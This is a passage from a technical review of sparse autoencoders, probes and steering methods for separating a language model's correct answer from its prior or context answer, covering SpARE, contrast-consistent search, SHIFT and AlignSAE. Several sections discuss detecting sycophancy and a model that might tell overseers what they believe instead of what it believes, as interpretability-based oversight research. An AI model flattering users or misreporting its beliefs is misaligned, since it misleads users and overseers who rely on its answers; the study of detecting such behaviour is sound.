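The link was strongest in the sparsest autoencoders, with a coefficient of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of 320 or more, it was not statistically significant. Among latents that Wang and colleagues had selected for their effect on the next token, the overall coefficient fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. They add that it can become negative, but none of the negative values was statistically significant. For TopK autoencoders, the coefficient was still clearly positive at 0.47.

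A weak link makes sense, because the descriptions come from passages that activate a latent, and these don't show what later layers do with its decoder direction.

The coefficient compares whole autoencoders by their average scores, so it doesn't show that a clearly described latent steers no better than an obscure one from the same dictionary. For a particular concept, a researcher can compare the candidate latent with a difference of class means by steering with each on the same prompts. The labelled examples used to find the latent are enough to compute that difference.

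## Separating the correct answer from the model's prior answer

Formality is easy to label, but it is harder to separate a correct answer from the answer a language model would have given anyway, because the two are usually the same. Without this distinction, we can't tell whether a model has taken new evidence into account or is only repeating what it learned in training.

### Three kinds of answer

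When a prompt contains a passage and a question about it, three answers can differ. The *ground-truth answer* is correct by a standard outside the model. The *context answer* is the one the passage supports, even if the passage is wrong. The *prior answer* is the one the model would give from its training alone.

| Question and passage | Context answer | Prior answer | Ground-truth answer |
|---|---|---|---|
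| Capital of France, with a passage that names London | London | Paris | Paris |
| British monarch in 2023, with an accurate news report and a model trained in 2021 | Charles III | Elizabeth II | Charles III |
| Capital of Australia, with a passage that names Melbourne and a model that would have guessed Sydney | Melbourne | Sydney | Canberra |

A researcher can find the prior answer by asking the model the question without the passage, and the context answer by reading the passage. Only the ground-truth answer requires checking facts in another source.

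Many experiments use only false passages, like the one about London. If the model knows the subject, its prior answer is also the correct one, so these experiments can separate the context answer from the other two but can't separate the correct answer from the prior answer. Doing that also requires accurate passages that contradict something the model gets wrong, like the report about the monarch. On an equal mix of these two cases, a detector that always favours the passage scores 50%, and so does one that always favours the prior answer.

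In the Australian example, a method that reads activations, such as a probe or an autoencoder, can find the right answer only if the model has some information that points to Canberra.

### A thousand pairs, a hundred conflicts

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 pairs, each with a question and a candidate answer. The candidate may or may not be correct, and may or may not be the model's prior answer.

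| | Prior answer | Not the prior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 450 | 50 |
| Incorrect | 50 | 450 |

The two labels agree on 900 pairs and disagree on the other 100, which are the conflict examples. A detector that detects only whether the candidate is the prior answer gets 90% of all pairs right when we test it on correctness, but 0% of the conflict examples.

A supervised probe can end up detecting the model's prior answer instead of the correct one. Suppose the first coordinate of the activation is 1 for correct candidates and −1 for incorrect ones. The second coordinate is 3 for the prior answer and −3 for anything else, so the model represents the prior answer more strongly. If the researcher trains only on the 900 pairs without a conflict, every activation is either (1, 3), labeled "correct", or (−1, −3), labeled "incorrect". Each example pushes the weights along the same line,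 so a probe that starts at zero ends up with weights proportional to (1, 3).

| Candidate | Activation | Score with weights (1, 3) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and prior | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Neither | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| Correct only | (1, −3) | −8 | 1 |
| Prior only | (−1, 3) | 8 | −1 |

A positive score means "correct", so a probe with weights (1, 3) misclassifies every conflict example. The labels marked correctness, but the probe mostly learned the stronger of two signals that fit the labels equally well. If the model had represented correctness more strongly, the same training would have produced a good detector by luck.

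Labelled conflict examples fix this. The weights (1, 3) give a high loss on them, so training moves the probe towards (1, 0). Without noise, as here, one conflict example would be enough if training went on for long enough, but real activations are noisy and require more examples.

Training does little to make a sparse autoencoder separate the two features, as with "legal" and "formal". Combined latents for "both", "correct only" and "prior only" again have a lower L1 than separate ones, and a small dictionary may have room for only one merged latent. If each feature has strength 1 when present and 0 when absent, merging them adds 0.05 to the average squared error over the 1,000 pairs. In ordinary training text, if one token in 1,000 ends a question and answer of this kind, separating the features reduces the average error per token by only 0.00005.

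Labels can help a researcher choose latents from a finished dictionary, though they can't change the dictionary itself. If it has separate latents, the conflict examples show which one follows correctness. If it has the three combined latents, a probe can track correctness by adding "both" to "correct only". If it has only the merged latent, labels don't help, because that latent's strength is 0.71 on both kinds of conflict and no threshold can separate them.

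### Steering with selected latents

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used labelled conflicts to select latents. Their method, SpARE, makes a model answer either from a passage or from memory:

1. Ask the model questions with passages that contradict what it has memorised. Sort the prompts by whether its answer followed the passage or its memory.
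2. Encode the activation at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer begins.
3. Rank the latents by mutual information, which measures how much a latent's strength reveals about the group a prompt belongs to. Keep those at the top.
4. Assign each of these latents to the group in which it is stronger on average, and record that average.
5. On a new prompt, weaken the latents of the unwanted group and strengthen those of the wanted one.

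Suppose the researcher wants an answer from memory. A latent from the passage group averages a strength of 3 but is now at 2, so SpARE removes the full 2. A latent from the memory group averages 4 but is now at 1, so SpARE adds 3. It multiplies both changes by a constant, usually about 2, and applies them to the original activation through the decoder directions. When Zhao and colleagues instead rebuilt the activation from the edited latents, accuracy fell almost to zero because of reconstruction error.

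They tested SpARE on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the wanted one on NQSwap, a dataset of questions with conflicting passages.

| Method | Memory, Llama 3 8B | Memory, Gemma 2 9B | Passage, Llama 3 8B | Passage, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.6 | 26.3 | 42.7 | 46.0 |
| Adding one group's activation and subtracting the other's | 37.9 | 27.7 | 51.9 | 46.9 |
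| Examples in the prompt | 43.7 | 43.1 | 73.4 | 70.2 |
| SpARE | 47.5 | 44.1 | 77.7 | 73.8 |

Here selected latents clearly beat a method much like the difference of class means, unlike in most of the previous section's steering comparisons. But the two methods differ in more than their directions. SpARE edits four layers of each Llama model and six of Gemma, and it adjusts each edit to the current strengths of the latents. When Zhao and colleagues made the same edit on every prompt instead, the results were close to those without steering. The class-mean method had no such adjustment, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the latents and how much from the adjustment.

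SpARE still shows that a public dictionary can contain the information needed for this choice. For Gemma 2 9B, it used on average fewer than 66 of the 131,072 latents in each layer (less than 0.05%). It needed at least 128 labelled examples to work well.

The labels record which source the model followed, so SpARE controls whether the model gives the context answer or the prior answer, regardless of which is correct. In one example, a passage mentions Geoffrey Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize, and the question is which notable award he is known for. Llama 2 7B names the Nobel Prize in Physics when steered towards the passage and the Turing Award when steered towards memory, and both answers are correct. In another example, the passage contains the false claim that Hinton wrote the song "Shake It Off", and only the answer from memory is correct.

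Zhao and colleagues also trained a linear probe to detect whether a passage contradicts the model's memory. It worked best on activations from the middle layers, where SpARE also steers most effectively. Such a probe could be used to warn users that a passage conflicts with the model's memory, but not to determine which is right.

### A supervised direction for the same choice

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) looks for a single direction that controls whether a model follows a passage. It uses pairs of prompts that share a passage and a question, but one prompt tells the model to ignore the passage and the other tells it to rely only on the passage. Since only the instruction differs, a direction that captures the difference can't reflect the passage's subject or the question's wording.

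They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to follow these instructions. To find the relevant layers, they copied the outputs of attention blocks from one prompt of a pair to the other. Copying the outputs from layers 12 to 16 switched the answer, but the context answer became readable only after layer 24. The model therefore seems to select a source before it retrieves the answer.

They then trained a direction u of length 1 at layer 16, much as distributed alignment search does. After training, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the activation's position along u by hand:

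x + (c − u·x)u

with c = 6 for the passage and c = −6 for memory. This formula also takes the current position into account, as SpARE's edits do, so a supervised direction can work without an autoencoder and still avoid pushing too far.

Minder and colleagues counted a question as correct only if the model gave the context answer with one setting and the prior answer with the other. Steering achieved this for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% when the fine-tuned model was given written instructions. The same direction scored 73% on the original instruction-following model, which had not been trained on the task. It scored 0% on the base model without examples in the prompt, which they attribute to that model's lack of training in following instructions. They found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

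This is strong evidence that these models represent the choice between passage and memory in a simple form. But the passages were counterfactual, so switching the model from "passage" to "memory" usually also changed its answer from false to true. A direction that meant "give the true answer" could have passed the same test. Ruling that out would require giving the model accurate passages on subjects it gets wrong and checking that setting c to −6 brings back the mistake.

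The direction also worked better when the passage stated the answer. In one dataset, the model is told that 5 = 9 and then asked for (5 + 1)/2, so it has to calculate the context answer, 5. Models were generally worse at this than at copying an answer from the passage.

### A division found without labels

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides activation space into groups of dimensions without labels or a sparsity penalty. The method assumes that many properties exclude each other. If the subject of a sentence is Alice, it isn't Bob, so a model can store both names in the same few dimensions. Properties that vary independently, such as the subject and the topic, need separate dimensions.

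Suppose a model stores three mutually exclusive features as directions in a horizontal plane and two others along the vertical axis. When projected onto the horizontal plane, every activation lies on one of three lines, close to many others. If we instead group one horizontal dimension with the vertical one, the activations scatter over a whole plane. The method therefore rotates the space until each activation has a close neighbour within every group of dimensions. It merges two groups if they still share too much information.

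To test whether this separates context from memory, the researchers gave models prompts in which Max Planck "won the Nobel Prize in Literature" and let them complete a second sentence about his prize. If an invented name replaces Planck in both sentences, the model has no remembered fact about that person to draw on. If it replaces only the first mention, the first sentence is no longer about Planck, so the context doesn't supply his prize. The researchers copied activations from these altered prompts into the original one, one group of dimensions at a time.

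In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one group of 256 of the 1,536 activation dimensions carried information from the model's memory. Copying this group's values from the prompt with two invented names raised the share of context answers from about 60% to 100%, while copying them from the other altered prompt left the share of prior answers unchanged. A different group of 64 dimensions mattered only for the answer from the passage. Huang and Hahn found a similar separation in Gemma 2 2B, but they urge caution because nobody knows in detail how these models carry out the task.

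An unsupervised method can therefore separate the two sources of an answer if its assumptions suit them. However, Huang and Hahn needed prompts with a known conflict to identify the groups. A group of 256 dimensions also holds much more than a single yes-or-no concept. They report that this group encodes knowledge about the current name or phrase, which the model can use to form a prior answer but which isn't marked as true or false.

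### Latents for known and unknown names

Ordinary autoencoders have also learned a similar distinction. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if the model got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest.

They then searched the public Gemma Scope autoencoders for latents that were active far more often on one group than on the other. To avoid latents that worked for only one type of name, such as athletes' names, they ranked each latent by its result on the type where it did worst. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

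The best latents worked for all four types of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, one latent responds to names like "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another responds to invented names like the player "Wilson Brown" and the film "20 Angry Men". The autoencoder learned this distinction without labels, which were used only afterwards to find the latents.

The latents also affect behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues took 100 questions about unknown names and steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with the latent for unknown names. The model refused almost every question, saying it lacked the information. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Steering with the latent for known names made the model invent a birth date for Wilson Brown. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so fine-tuning probably reused a signal the base model already had. The effects were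 weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

This signal relates to how reliable the prior answer is. If the model doesn't recognise a name, its answer from memory is probably a guess, and a passage deserves more weight. But the latent responds to the name in the question, so it has the same strength for every candidate answer. In the example with 1,000 pairs, it could help identify which questions to check, but not which candidate is correct. A model can also recognise a famous name and still be wrong about it. Ferrando and colleagues report other latents, apparently for uncertainty, that help predict incorrect answers.

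### Searching for truth without labels

Before autoencoders became popular, Burns and colleagues tried to find truth itself without labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It answers each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", takes the activation for each version, and trains a probe to turn these into two probabilities of being true, p₊ and p₋. The loss is

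(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, a probe could reach zero loss by always outputting 0.5. With both terms, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and colleagues hoped that few properties other than truth would be so consistent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy this condition. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse otherwise. Its loss would be zero on every question, even though its output doesn't depend on which answer is correct. The model's prior answer also satisfies the condition, because a model that would answer "Yes" to a question wouldn't also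 answer "No".

In some of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, unsupervised methods also learned a prominent feature other than knowledge. CCS removes one such feature, the difference in wording between the "Yes" and "No" versions, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty, for example in distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is playing would believe.

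Only part of this criticism applies to sparse autoencoders. CCS finds a single direction, so it can find a prominent feature instead of truth, while a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can include both. But the reconstruction loss also favours features that the model represents strongly, and someone still has to identify the latent for truth among tens of thousands of others. Testing for consistency under negation can't identify it, because a latent for the model's prior answer would also pass.

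Recent work mostly adds labels. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) compares what a model believes with how it explains its answers. To find the belief, it uses neutral questions, such as whether a given answer is factually correct, half with a true answer and half with a false one. A classifier with an L1 penalty then learns to tell the two apart using the autoencoder's latents, and its weights form a "truth direction". Neutral wording keeps a user's opinion from influencing the direction. But if the model already knows most of the answers, the labels match its prior answers almost as well as they match the truth. That may be acceptable for measuring belief, but it would be a serious problem for detecting truth where the model's belief is wrong.

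Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is another case of choosing between sources, because a user's opinion in the prompt acts as a context answer. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a probe on raw activations recognised sycophancy with 100% accuracy on familiar data, while a probe on autoencoder latents reached 93–100%. The study uses the latents because people can inspect them and trace them back to individual neurons to retrain. Since both probes scored close to 100%, the test gives little evidence about which would do better on harder cases.

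*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) picks latents whose descriptions relate to sycophancy and tracks how strongly they activate while a model reasons. It compares 50 cases in which reasoning reduces sycophancy with 50 in which reasoning hides or increases it. Choosing latents this way needs no labels, but it relies on their descriptions. A latent for agreeing with someone could be active both when a model flatters a user and when the user is right, and only conflict examples would show the difference.

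### When nobody can label the conflicts

Sometimes a researcher has no labelled conflict examples. Sam Marks describes this as the problem of telling behaviourally identical classifiers apart. Two classifiers give the same output on every available input, but only one does so for the intended reason. In the example with 1,000 pairs, a researcher who has only the 900 without a conflict faces this problem, because "correct" and "the model's prior answer" give the same result on all of them.

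Marks is most interested in a version of this problem in which a model might tell a human either "what I think is the correct answer" or "what they think is the correct answer". As long as people can check the answers themselves, a capable model gives the same reply in both cases. The replies differ on questions that people get wrong, which are also the questions they can't label correctly. He estimates that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated. In his view, most of the value comes from overseeing how a model reaches its answers when no data can isolate the unwanted part of that process.

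He and his colleagues proposed a method for this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), called SHIFT, or Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later critique, describes its steps:

1. Train a classifier on the available data and find the latents that contribute most to its accuracy.
2. Have a person inspect each of these latents and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
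3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data, with those latents still at zero.

One test of SHIFT used short biographies. A probe on the small model Pythia-70M was trained to tell nurses from professors, but all the nurses in its training data were women and all the professors were men. The probe was only 63% accurate on balanced data because it had mostly learned gender. The researchers judged that 55 of the 67 latents that mattered most were about gender. Removing these raised the accuracy to 88.5%, and further training on the biased data raised it to 93%, as good as a probe trained on balanced data. The method needed no labeled examples of male nurses or female professors.

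### Objections to SHIFT

The critique shows that this task was too easy by deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and training a new probe on what is left. The last column of the table gives the probe's lowest accuracy across the four groups, one of which is male nurses.

| Method | Accuracy on balanced data | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all 55 gender latents | 88.5% | 76% |
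| Remove only the 10 that read the input words directly | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Remove only the other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Delete gendered words, probe at layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |

Ten latents that respond to individual words had more effect than the other 45 combined. At layer 4, which SHIFT used, deleting words worked less well than SHIFT with further training. But a researcher free to choose the layer could match SHIFT without an autoencoder. SHIFT may have worked here only because it amounted to deleting gendered words. If so, it would fail wherever deleting words fails, including at separating a correct answer from the model's prior answer, which no list of words can do.

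Marks says the result makes him less confident that SHIFT will work on harder tasks. He maintains that the argument for it still stands, because almost no other technique can remove an unwanted concept without data that isolates it. Deleting words also requires knowing which ones to delete, whereas inspecting latents might reveal a misleading property that nobody had suspected.

Another objection is that SHIFT does use conflict examples, though without labels, because people name latents by reading ordinary text, which mentions male nurses and female professors. Marks replied that the biased biographies alone would probably have been enough, since people would notice if a latent were active only on female pronouns. They couldn't strictly rule out that it responds to female pronouns only when these refer to a nurse, but he thinks that hypothesis is crazy. He concedes that larger models and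 subtler behaviour could make such alternatives harder to dismiss.

A latent that seems to represent the correct answer could plausibly represent the model's prior answer instead. A latent that is active on "Paris is the capital of France" and other familiar truths could stand for "true", "what I would have said", "what well-informed people believe" or "common knowledge", and no set of familiar truths can distinguish these meanings. Marks himself expects SHIFT to fail at the naming step when the task is to separate truth from what smart people think is true.

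SHIFT also depends on a dictionary that has already separated the concepts. If the dictionary has one latent for "correct and prior" and others for the conflicts, only the first is active on the 900 pairs the researcher can see. The classifier stops working if the researcher removes that latent, and still can't distinguish the correct answer from the prior answer if they keep it.

Marks is more optimistic about cases where the unwanted classifier has to rely on something clearly suspicious. Suppose a system should report whether a diamond is still in a vault but has learned to report whether the cameras show one. It has to process information about cameras on every input, and a latent for cameras would be easy to recognise. Similarly, a latent for how clever the user seems would be a warning sign if it changed the content of an answer and not just the wording.

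The critique adds that researchers have mostly practised on pairs of concepts such as gender and profession, or a product's category and a reviewer's opinion of the product. Its suggestions include using autoencoders to find out what affects the scores that reward models give a chatbot's answers during training, and removing latents that favour flattery over correctness.

One commenter asked Marks whether the problem would arise in practice, since the effort that goes into interpretability could go into collecting conflict examples instead. Researchers can often collect such examples for correct and prior answers. They can ask a model thousands of questions with known answers, keep those it gets wrong, and add accurate passages that correct it. They can then use these labelled conflicts to train a probe or choose latents. This method doesn't work for questions whose answers nobody can check,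 where researchers can only hope that a detector trained on checkable questions still identifies the correct answer.

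## Training the autoencoder with labels

Researchers can use labels during training to influence which latents an autoencoder learns, as well as afterward to choose among them. During training, they can use labels to select the text or add terms to the loss. Some methods need only a small sample of relevant text, while others need a label on every training example.

### Choosing the training text

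In the example with 1,000 pairs, separating "correct" from "the model's prior answer" lowered the average error by only 0.00005, because only one token in 1,000 ended a question and answer. If one token in five did, the same separation would lower the error by 0.01.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) uses this idea to capture rare concepts. Researchers collect a small set of texts about a subject, such as toxic language, and retrieve similar texts from the language model's training data. They then continue training an existing autoencoder on activations from these texts. The extra chat training that Smith and colleagues tried for harmful requests was similar but less targeted.

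Training on more text about a rare concept gives that concept more weight in the loss, but the loss still has no term for it. Suppose a third of the training text is both legal and formal, a third is only legal and a third is only formal. Separate latents for "legal" and "formal" have an average L1 of 1.33. Three combined latents, one for each kind of text, have an average of 1.14, so they still give a lower loss. Better training text can help an autoencoder learn something about a rare subject, but it doesn't guarantee a latent for "legal" alone.

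### Learning from pairs of texts

A sparse shift autoencoder learns from the difference between two activations instead of from single activations. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pretty pink round matte frame and an ugly grey round metallic frame. The shape and the object are the same and cancel out, so the autoencoder has to represent only the changes in descriptive adjective, colour and texture.

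The encoder and decoder are both linear, apart from offsets, and strengths can be negative. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average L1 below a fixed limit. It requires no labels for what changed between the two texts in a pair. Joshi and colleagues suggest that any two texts from a dataset can form a pair, although their experiments used deliberately contrasting pairs.

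They prove that the solution is unique, up to the order and scale of the latents, under these conditions:

- The activation is a linear function of the concepts.
- The directions of the concepts that change are linearly independent, so there can't be more of these concepts than dimensions.
- For any concept, there are pairs in which it stays the same while each of the others changes.
- When several concepts change together, the sizes of their changes vary continuously and aren't tied to each other.
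- The autoencoder has one latent for each concept that changes, and its limit on L0 equals the true average number of changes.

Concepts can change together most of the time, but if they always do, they still can't be separated. This condition is much weaker than the one in Chen and colleagues' theorem for ordinary autoencoders, which required that features rarely occur together.

The condition about sizes matters for the concepts "legal" and "formal". Suppose 98% of the pairs differ in both "legal" and "formal", 1% only in "legal" and 1% only in "formal". The table compares the correct dictionary with one that has a merged latent for both concepts and a latent for "legal".

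| What changes | Latents needed, correct dictionary | Latents needed, merged and "legal" |
|---|---|---|
| Both, by the same amount | 2 | 1 |
| Both, by different amounts | 2 | 2 |
| Only "legal" | 1 | 1 |
| Only "formal" | 1 | 2 |

If both concepts always change by the same amount, the correct dictionary has an average L0 of 1.98 and the merged one has 1.01, so the wrong dictionary is sparser. If the amounts vary independently, the merged dictionary's average rises to 1.99, and the correct one is sparser by 0.01. The theorem therefore doesn't cover yes-or-no concepts that the model stores at a fixed strength. Where it does apply, the correct dictionary may be only slightly sparser.

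The experiments also differ from the theorem. Training limits L1, whereas the proof is about L0. The autoencoders had as many latents as the activation has dimensions, because nobody knows how many concepts change in real text. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of latents beyond the number of changing concepts, the latents matched the concepts much less closely, but steering improved.

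They measured the match by the correlation between latents and concept labels, where 1 is perfect. These are some of the results for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
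| Gender and profession (Bias in Bios) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The sparse shift autoencoder outperformed the probe on all four datasets of simple word pairs but did worse than the probe on all four real datasets. In the dataset with correlated concepts, only one concept changes within each pair, so the pairs already isolate the two concepts. Such pairs are hard to find when nobody can label the conflicts between a correct answer and a prior answer.

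Joshi and colleagues also used words about occupations to learn a direction for changing English to French, and tested it on words for household objects. It transferred better than directions from ordinary autoencoders. A researcher still has to find out which latent stands for which concept, either with labels or by steering with each latent and reading the output.

### Anchoring a concept with a few labels

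Another approach is to decide in advance where a concept should go. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) tested this on small autoencoders that reconstruct colours from their red, green and blue values, without using a language model. "Sparse" in the title refers to the labels. The autoencoders had only four or five latents, which form a vector of length 1.

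Fraser and Wielopolski wanted red to lie along the first latent. They labelled about 83 of the 96,064 training samples as red, or 0.09%, and added two terms to the reconstruction error. The anchor term applies to the labelled samples. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the latent vector and the chosen direction, so minimizing it pulls red towards that direction. The separation term spreads all the samples out by penalizing pairs that point in nearly the same direction. It raises the cosine similarity of each pair to the power of 100, so a pair with a similarity of 0.99 adds 0.37 to the sum and a pair with 0.9 adds 0.00003.

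Removing the part of the latent vector along the red direction raised the error for red from 0 to 0.28, slightly more than the 0.25 that answering "middle grey" would give. The error for lime, cyan and purple stayed at 0. But when the team deleted the first latent by setting its weights to zero, the error rose as much for cyan as for red. The anchor had placed red on the first latent but had not kept other colours off it. In a version with extra terms that push all samples away from the first latent, deleting that latent raised the error for red but not for cyan.

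These results come from the most selective of the best models among 60 training runs, though all 60 produced the intended arrangement. The task also suits the method because similar colours have similar numerical values, so a few labelled reds can help the model arrange similar colours that have no labels. A few dozen labels might not be enough for a concept such as correctness, since two correct answers may have little else in common.

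### AlignSAE

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) label every example in the supervised stage of training and reserve one latent, which they call a slot, for each concept. The rest of the dictionary is free latents, which represent whatever the slots leave out. The concepts are relations, such as a person's university or employer, and the task is to recognise which relation a question asks about.

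Training starts with 100 passes through the data in which the autoencoder only learns to reconstruct activations. During another 500 passes, it minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The squared error, averaged over the activation's coordinates | 1 |
| Sparsity | The strengths of the free latents | 0.001 |
| Alignment | A low share for the slot that matches the label | 1 |
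| Orthogonality | Slots and free latents that rise and fall together | 0.01 |
| Value | Failure to predict the first token of the answer from the matching slot | 0.5 |

For the alignment term, a softmax turns the slot strengths into shares that add up to 1. The share of slot r is

p(r) = e^(z(r)) / (e^(z(1)) + e^(z(2)) + …)

and the penalty is −log p for the labelled relation. With six slots, a strength of 4 in the correct slot and 0 in the others gives a share of 0.92 and a penalty of 0.09. If all six strengths are 0, the share is 1/6 and the penalty is 1.79.

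A slot, like every encoder row, has the form of a linear probe, so the alignment term trains a set of probes inside the autoencoder. These probes can pick up the same spurious correlations. A "correct" slot trained only on the 900 pairs without a conflict could match every training label and still be wrong on all 100 pairs with a conflict.

The orthogonality term can make this worse. Suppose "legal" has a slot and "formal" has only a free latent. The two are nearly always active together, so the penalty is high. Training can lower the penalty by moving formality into the "legal" slot. Giving "formal" its own slot would prevent that, because the penalty doesn't compare slots with each other. But the softmax assumes that each example has exactly one concept, so a text that is both legal and formal would need a different alignment term, with a separate yes-or-no label for each slot.

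### One-hop and two-hop questions

Yang and colleagues tested AlignSAE on GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned on artificial data. In the one-hop task, the model learned invented biographies of 1,000 people and answered questions about six relations. They trained the autoencoder on questions like "Where was Angela Maddox Gates born?" and tested it on other wordings, such as "What is Angela Maddox Gates's birth city?"

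The two-hop task combines two of 20 relations, as in "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The model first names the mentor and then the mentor's classmate. The "mentor" slot should be active when the model produces the first name, and the "classmate" slot when it produces the second.

To test control, the team added a slot's decoder direction to the activation, multiplied by a chosen strength. A swap succeeded if the model gave the right answer for the new relation. For example, strengthening the "university" slot on a question about someone's date of birth made the model name that person's university. These are the results at layer 6:

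| | One-hop | Two-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Slots | 6 | 20 |
| Free latents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Correct slot is the most active | 100% (91% with new wordings) | 100% |
| Successful swaps | 84.7% | 7.86% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 94.8% for one-hop swaps, but its detailed results give 84.7% for the best setting at this layer. The success rate was 54% at a strength of 1, 85% at 2 and 23% at 10. At a strength of 2, about three-quarters of the failed swaps produced a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong university.

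In the two-hop task, the slots identified every relation but gave little control over the answer. Fewer than one in ten swaps succeeded with AlignSAE, though this was still better than the 1.5–2.7% or so with an ordinary autoencoder. Yang and colleagues suggest that the final name depends on information from many earlier tokens, while their edit changes one token at one layer.

Removing individual loss terms shows what each one contributes to the one-hop results:

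| Version | Correct slot is the most active (new wordings) | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 91% | 84.7% |
| Without alignment | 17% | 5.3% |
| Without orthogonality | 69% | 4.6% |
| Without value | 17% | 72% |

Guessing would find the correct slot 17% of the time. The orthogonality term matters most for control, probably because without it the free latents keep much of the information about the relation. The effect of the value term is harder to explain. Without it, the most active slot was no longer the right one, even though the loss still included the alignment term. Yet most swaps worked at a very high strength.

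The value term does not guarantee that a slot predicts the answer itself and not just its type, although Yang and colleagues describe it that way. In one of their tests, the average penalty for this term was 3.41, which is what you would get by guessing among 30 equally likely tokens. A reader can tell from the "university" slot that the question is about a university, but can't reliably tell which one.

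Another test used 91 relations from FB15K, a database of facts. The correct slot was the most active on 98.7% of training examples and 75.7% of examples with new wordings or people, compared with about 1% for guessing. This suggests that recognition can scale to more concepts, but the test didn't include swaps.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their training creates the one-to-one match between slots and relations, which may not reflect how GPT-2 stores the relations. The successful one-hop swaps show that the slots' decoder directions affect the answer, but not that the model has a separate unit for each relation. Each step also involves only one relation, so neither task tests whether slots can separate concepts that usually occur together.

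### Supervised autoencoders for images

An even stricter design assigns every latent to an attribute before training. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) applied it to Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model, in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*. They wrote about 1,500 prompts from a list of attributes, such as blond hair or sitting in a car, and reserved ten latents for each attribute. These latents are zero when a prompt doesn't include the attribute. Training learns their values for the prompts that do, along with a decoder that rebuilds the model's internal representation of the prompt, so the method needs no encoder or L1 penalty.

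Each attribute's ten values are the same in every prompt that contains it, so with a ReLU the decoder turns them into one fixed vector per attribute. The reconstruction is the sum of these vectors, and minimising its error amounts to linear regression on the labels, which Makelov and colleagues recommend for correlated concepts. The basic version is therefore a set of supervised directions, although it is called an autoencoder.

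El Harzli and colleagues used it to replace brown hair with blond hair in combinations missing from the training prompts. They looked at more than 50 images and found the right hair colour in all of them, although the edits sometimes changed other parts of an image. The design guarantees that an attribute's latents are inactive when its label is absent. But it has no free latents for anything outside the list, and it has no encoder, so it can't detect attributes in a new prompt.

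*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps free latents and works with image classifiers. One AI model labels whether a concept such as "beard" is present, and another marks where it is in the image. The concept part of the autoencoder learns to predict both labels and then to reconstruct the classifier's activations from them. The team then freezes this part and trains the free latents to reconstruct the rest of the activations.

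Labels showing where a concept appears help to separate it from the background. On images of faces, the concept part reconstructed the background with about 1.4 to 1.5 times as much error as the face, as expected if that part represents only facial concepts. For a method trained without location labels, the ratio was about 1. But mistakes by the labelling models also enter the training, and Ding and colleagues warn that these mistakes could impose a misleading interpretation on the classifier. Location labels would help little with a concept like "correct", which has no particular location in an image or text.

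*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses supervision only after training an ordinary autoencoder on an image generator. It freezes the encoder and learns a linear map from the latents to a change in the activation that should, for example, make a face smile. It then edits only the latents with the largest weights in this map. The map can combine latents that each represent part of a concept, but it can't separate two concepts that share one latent.

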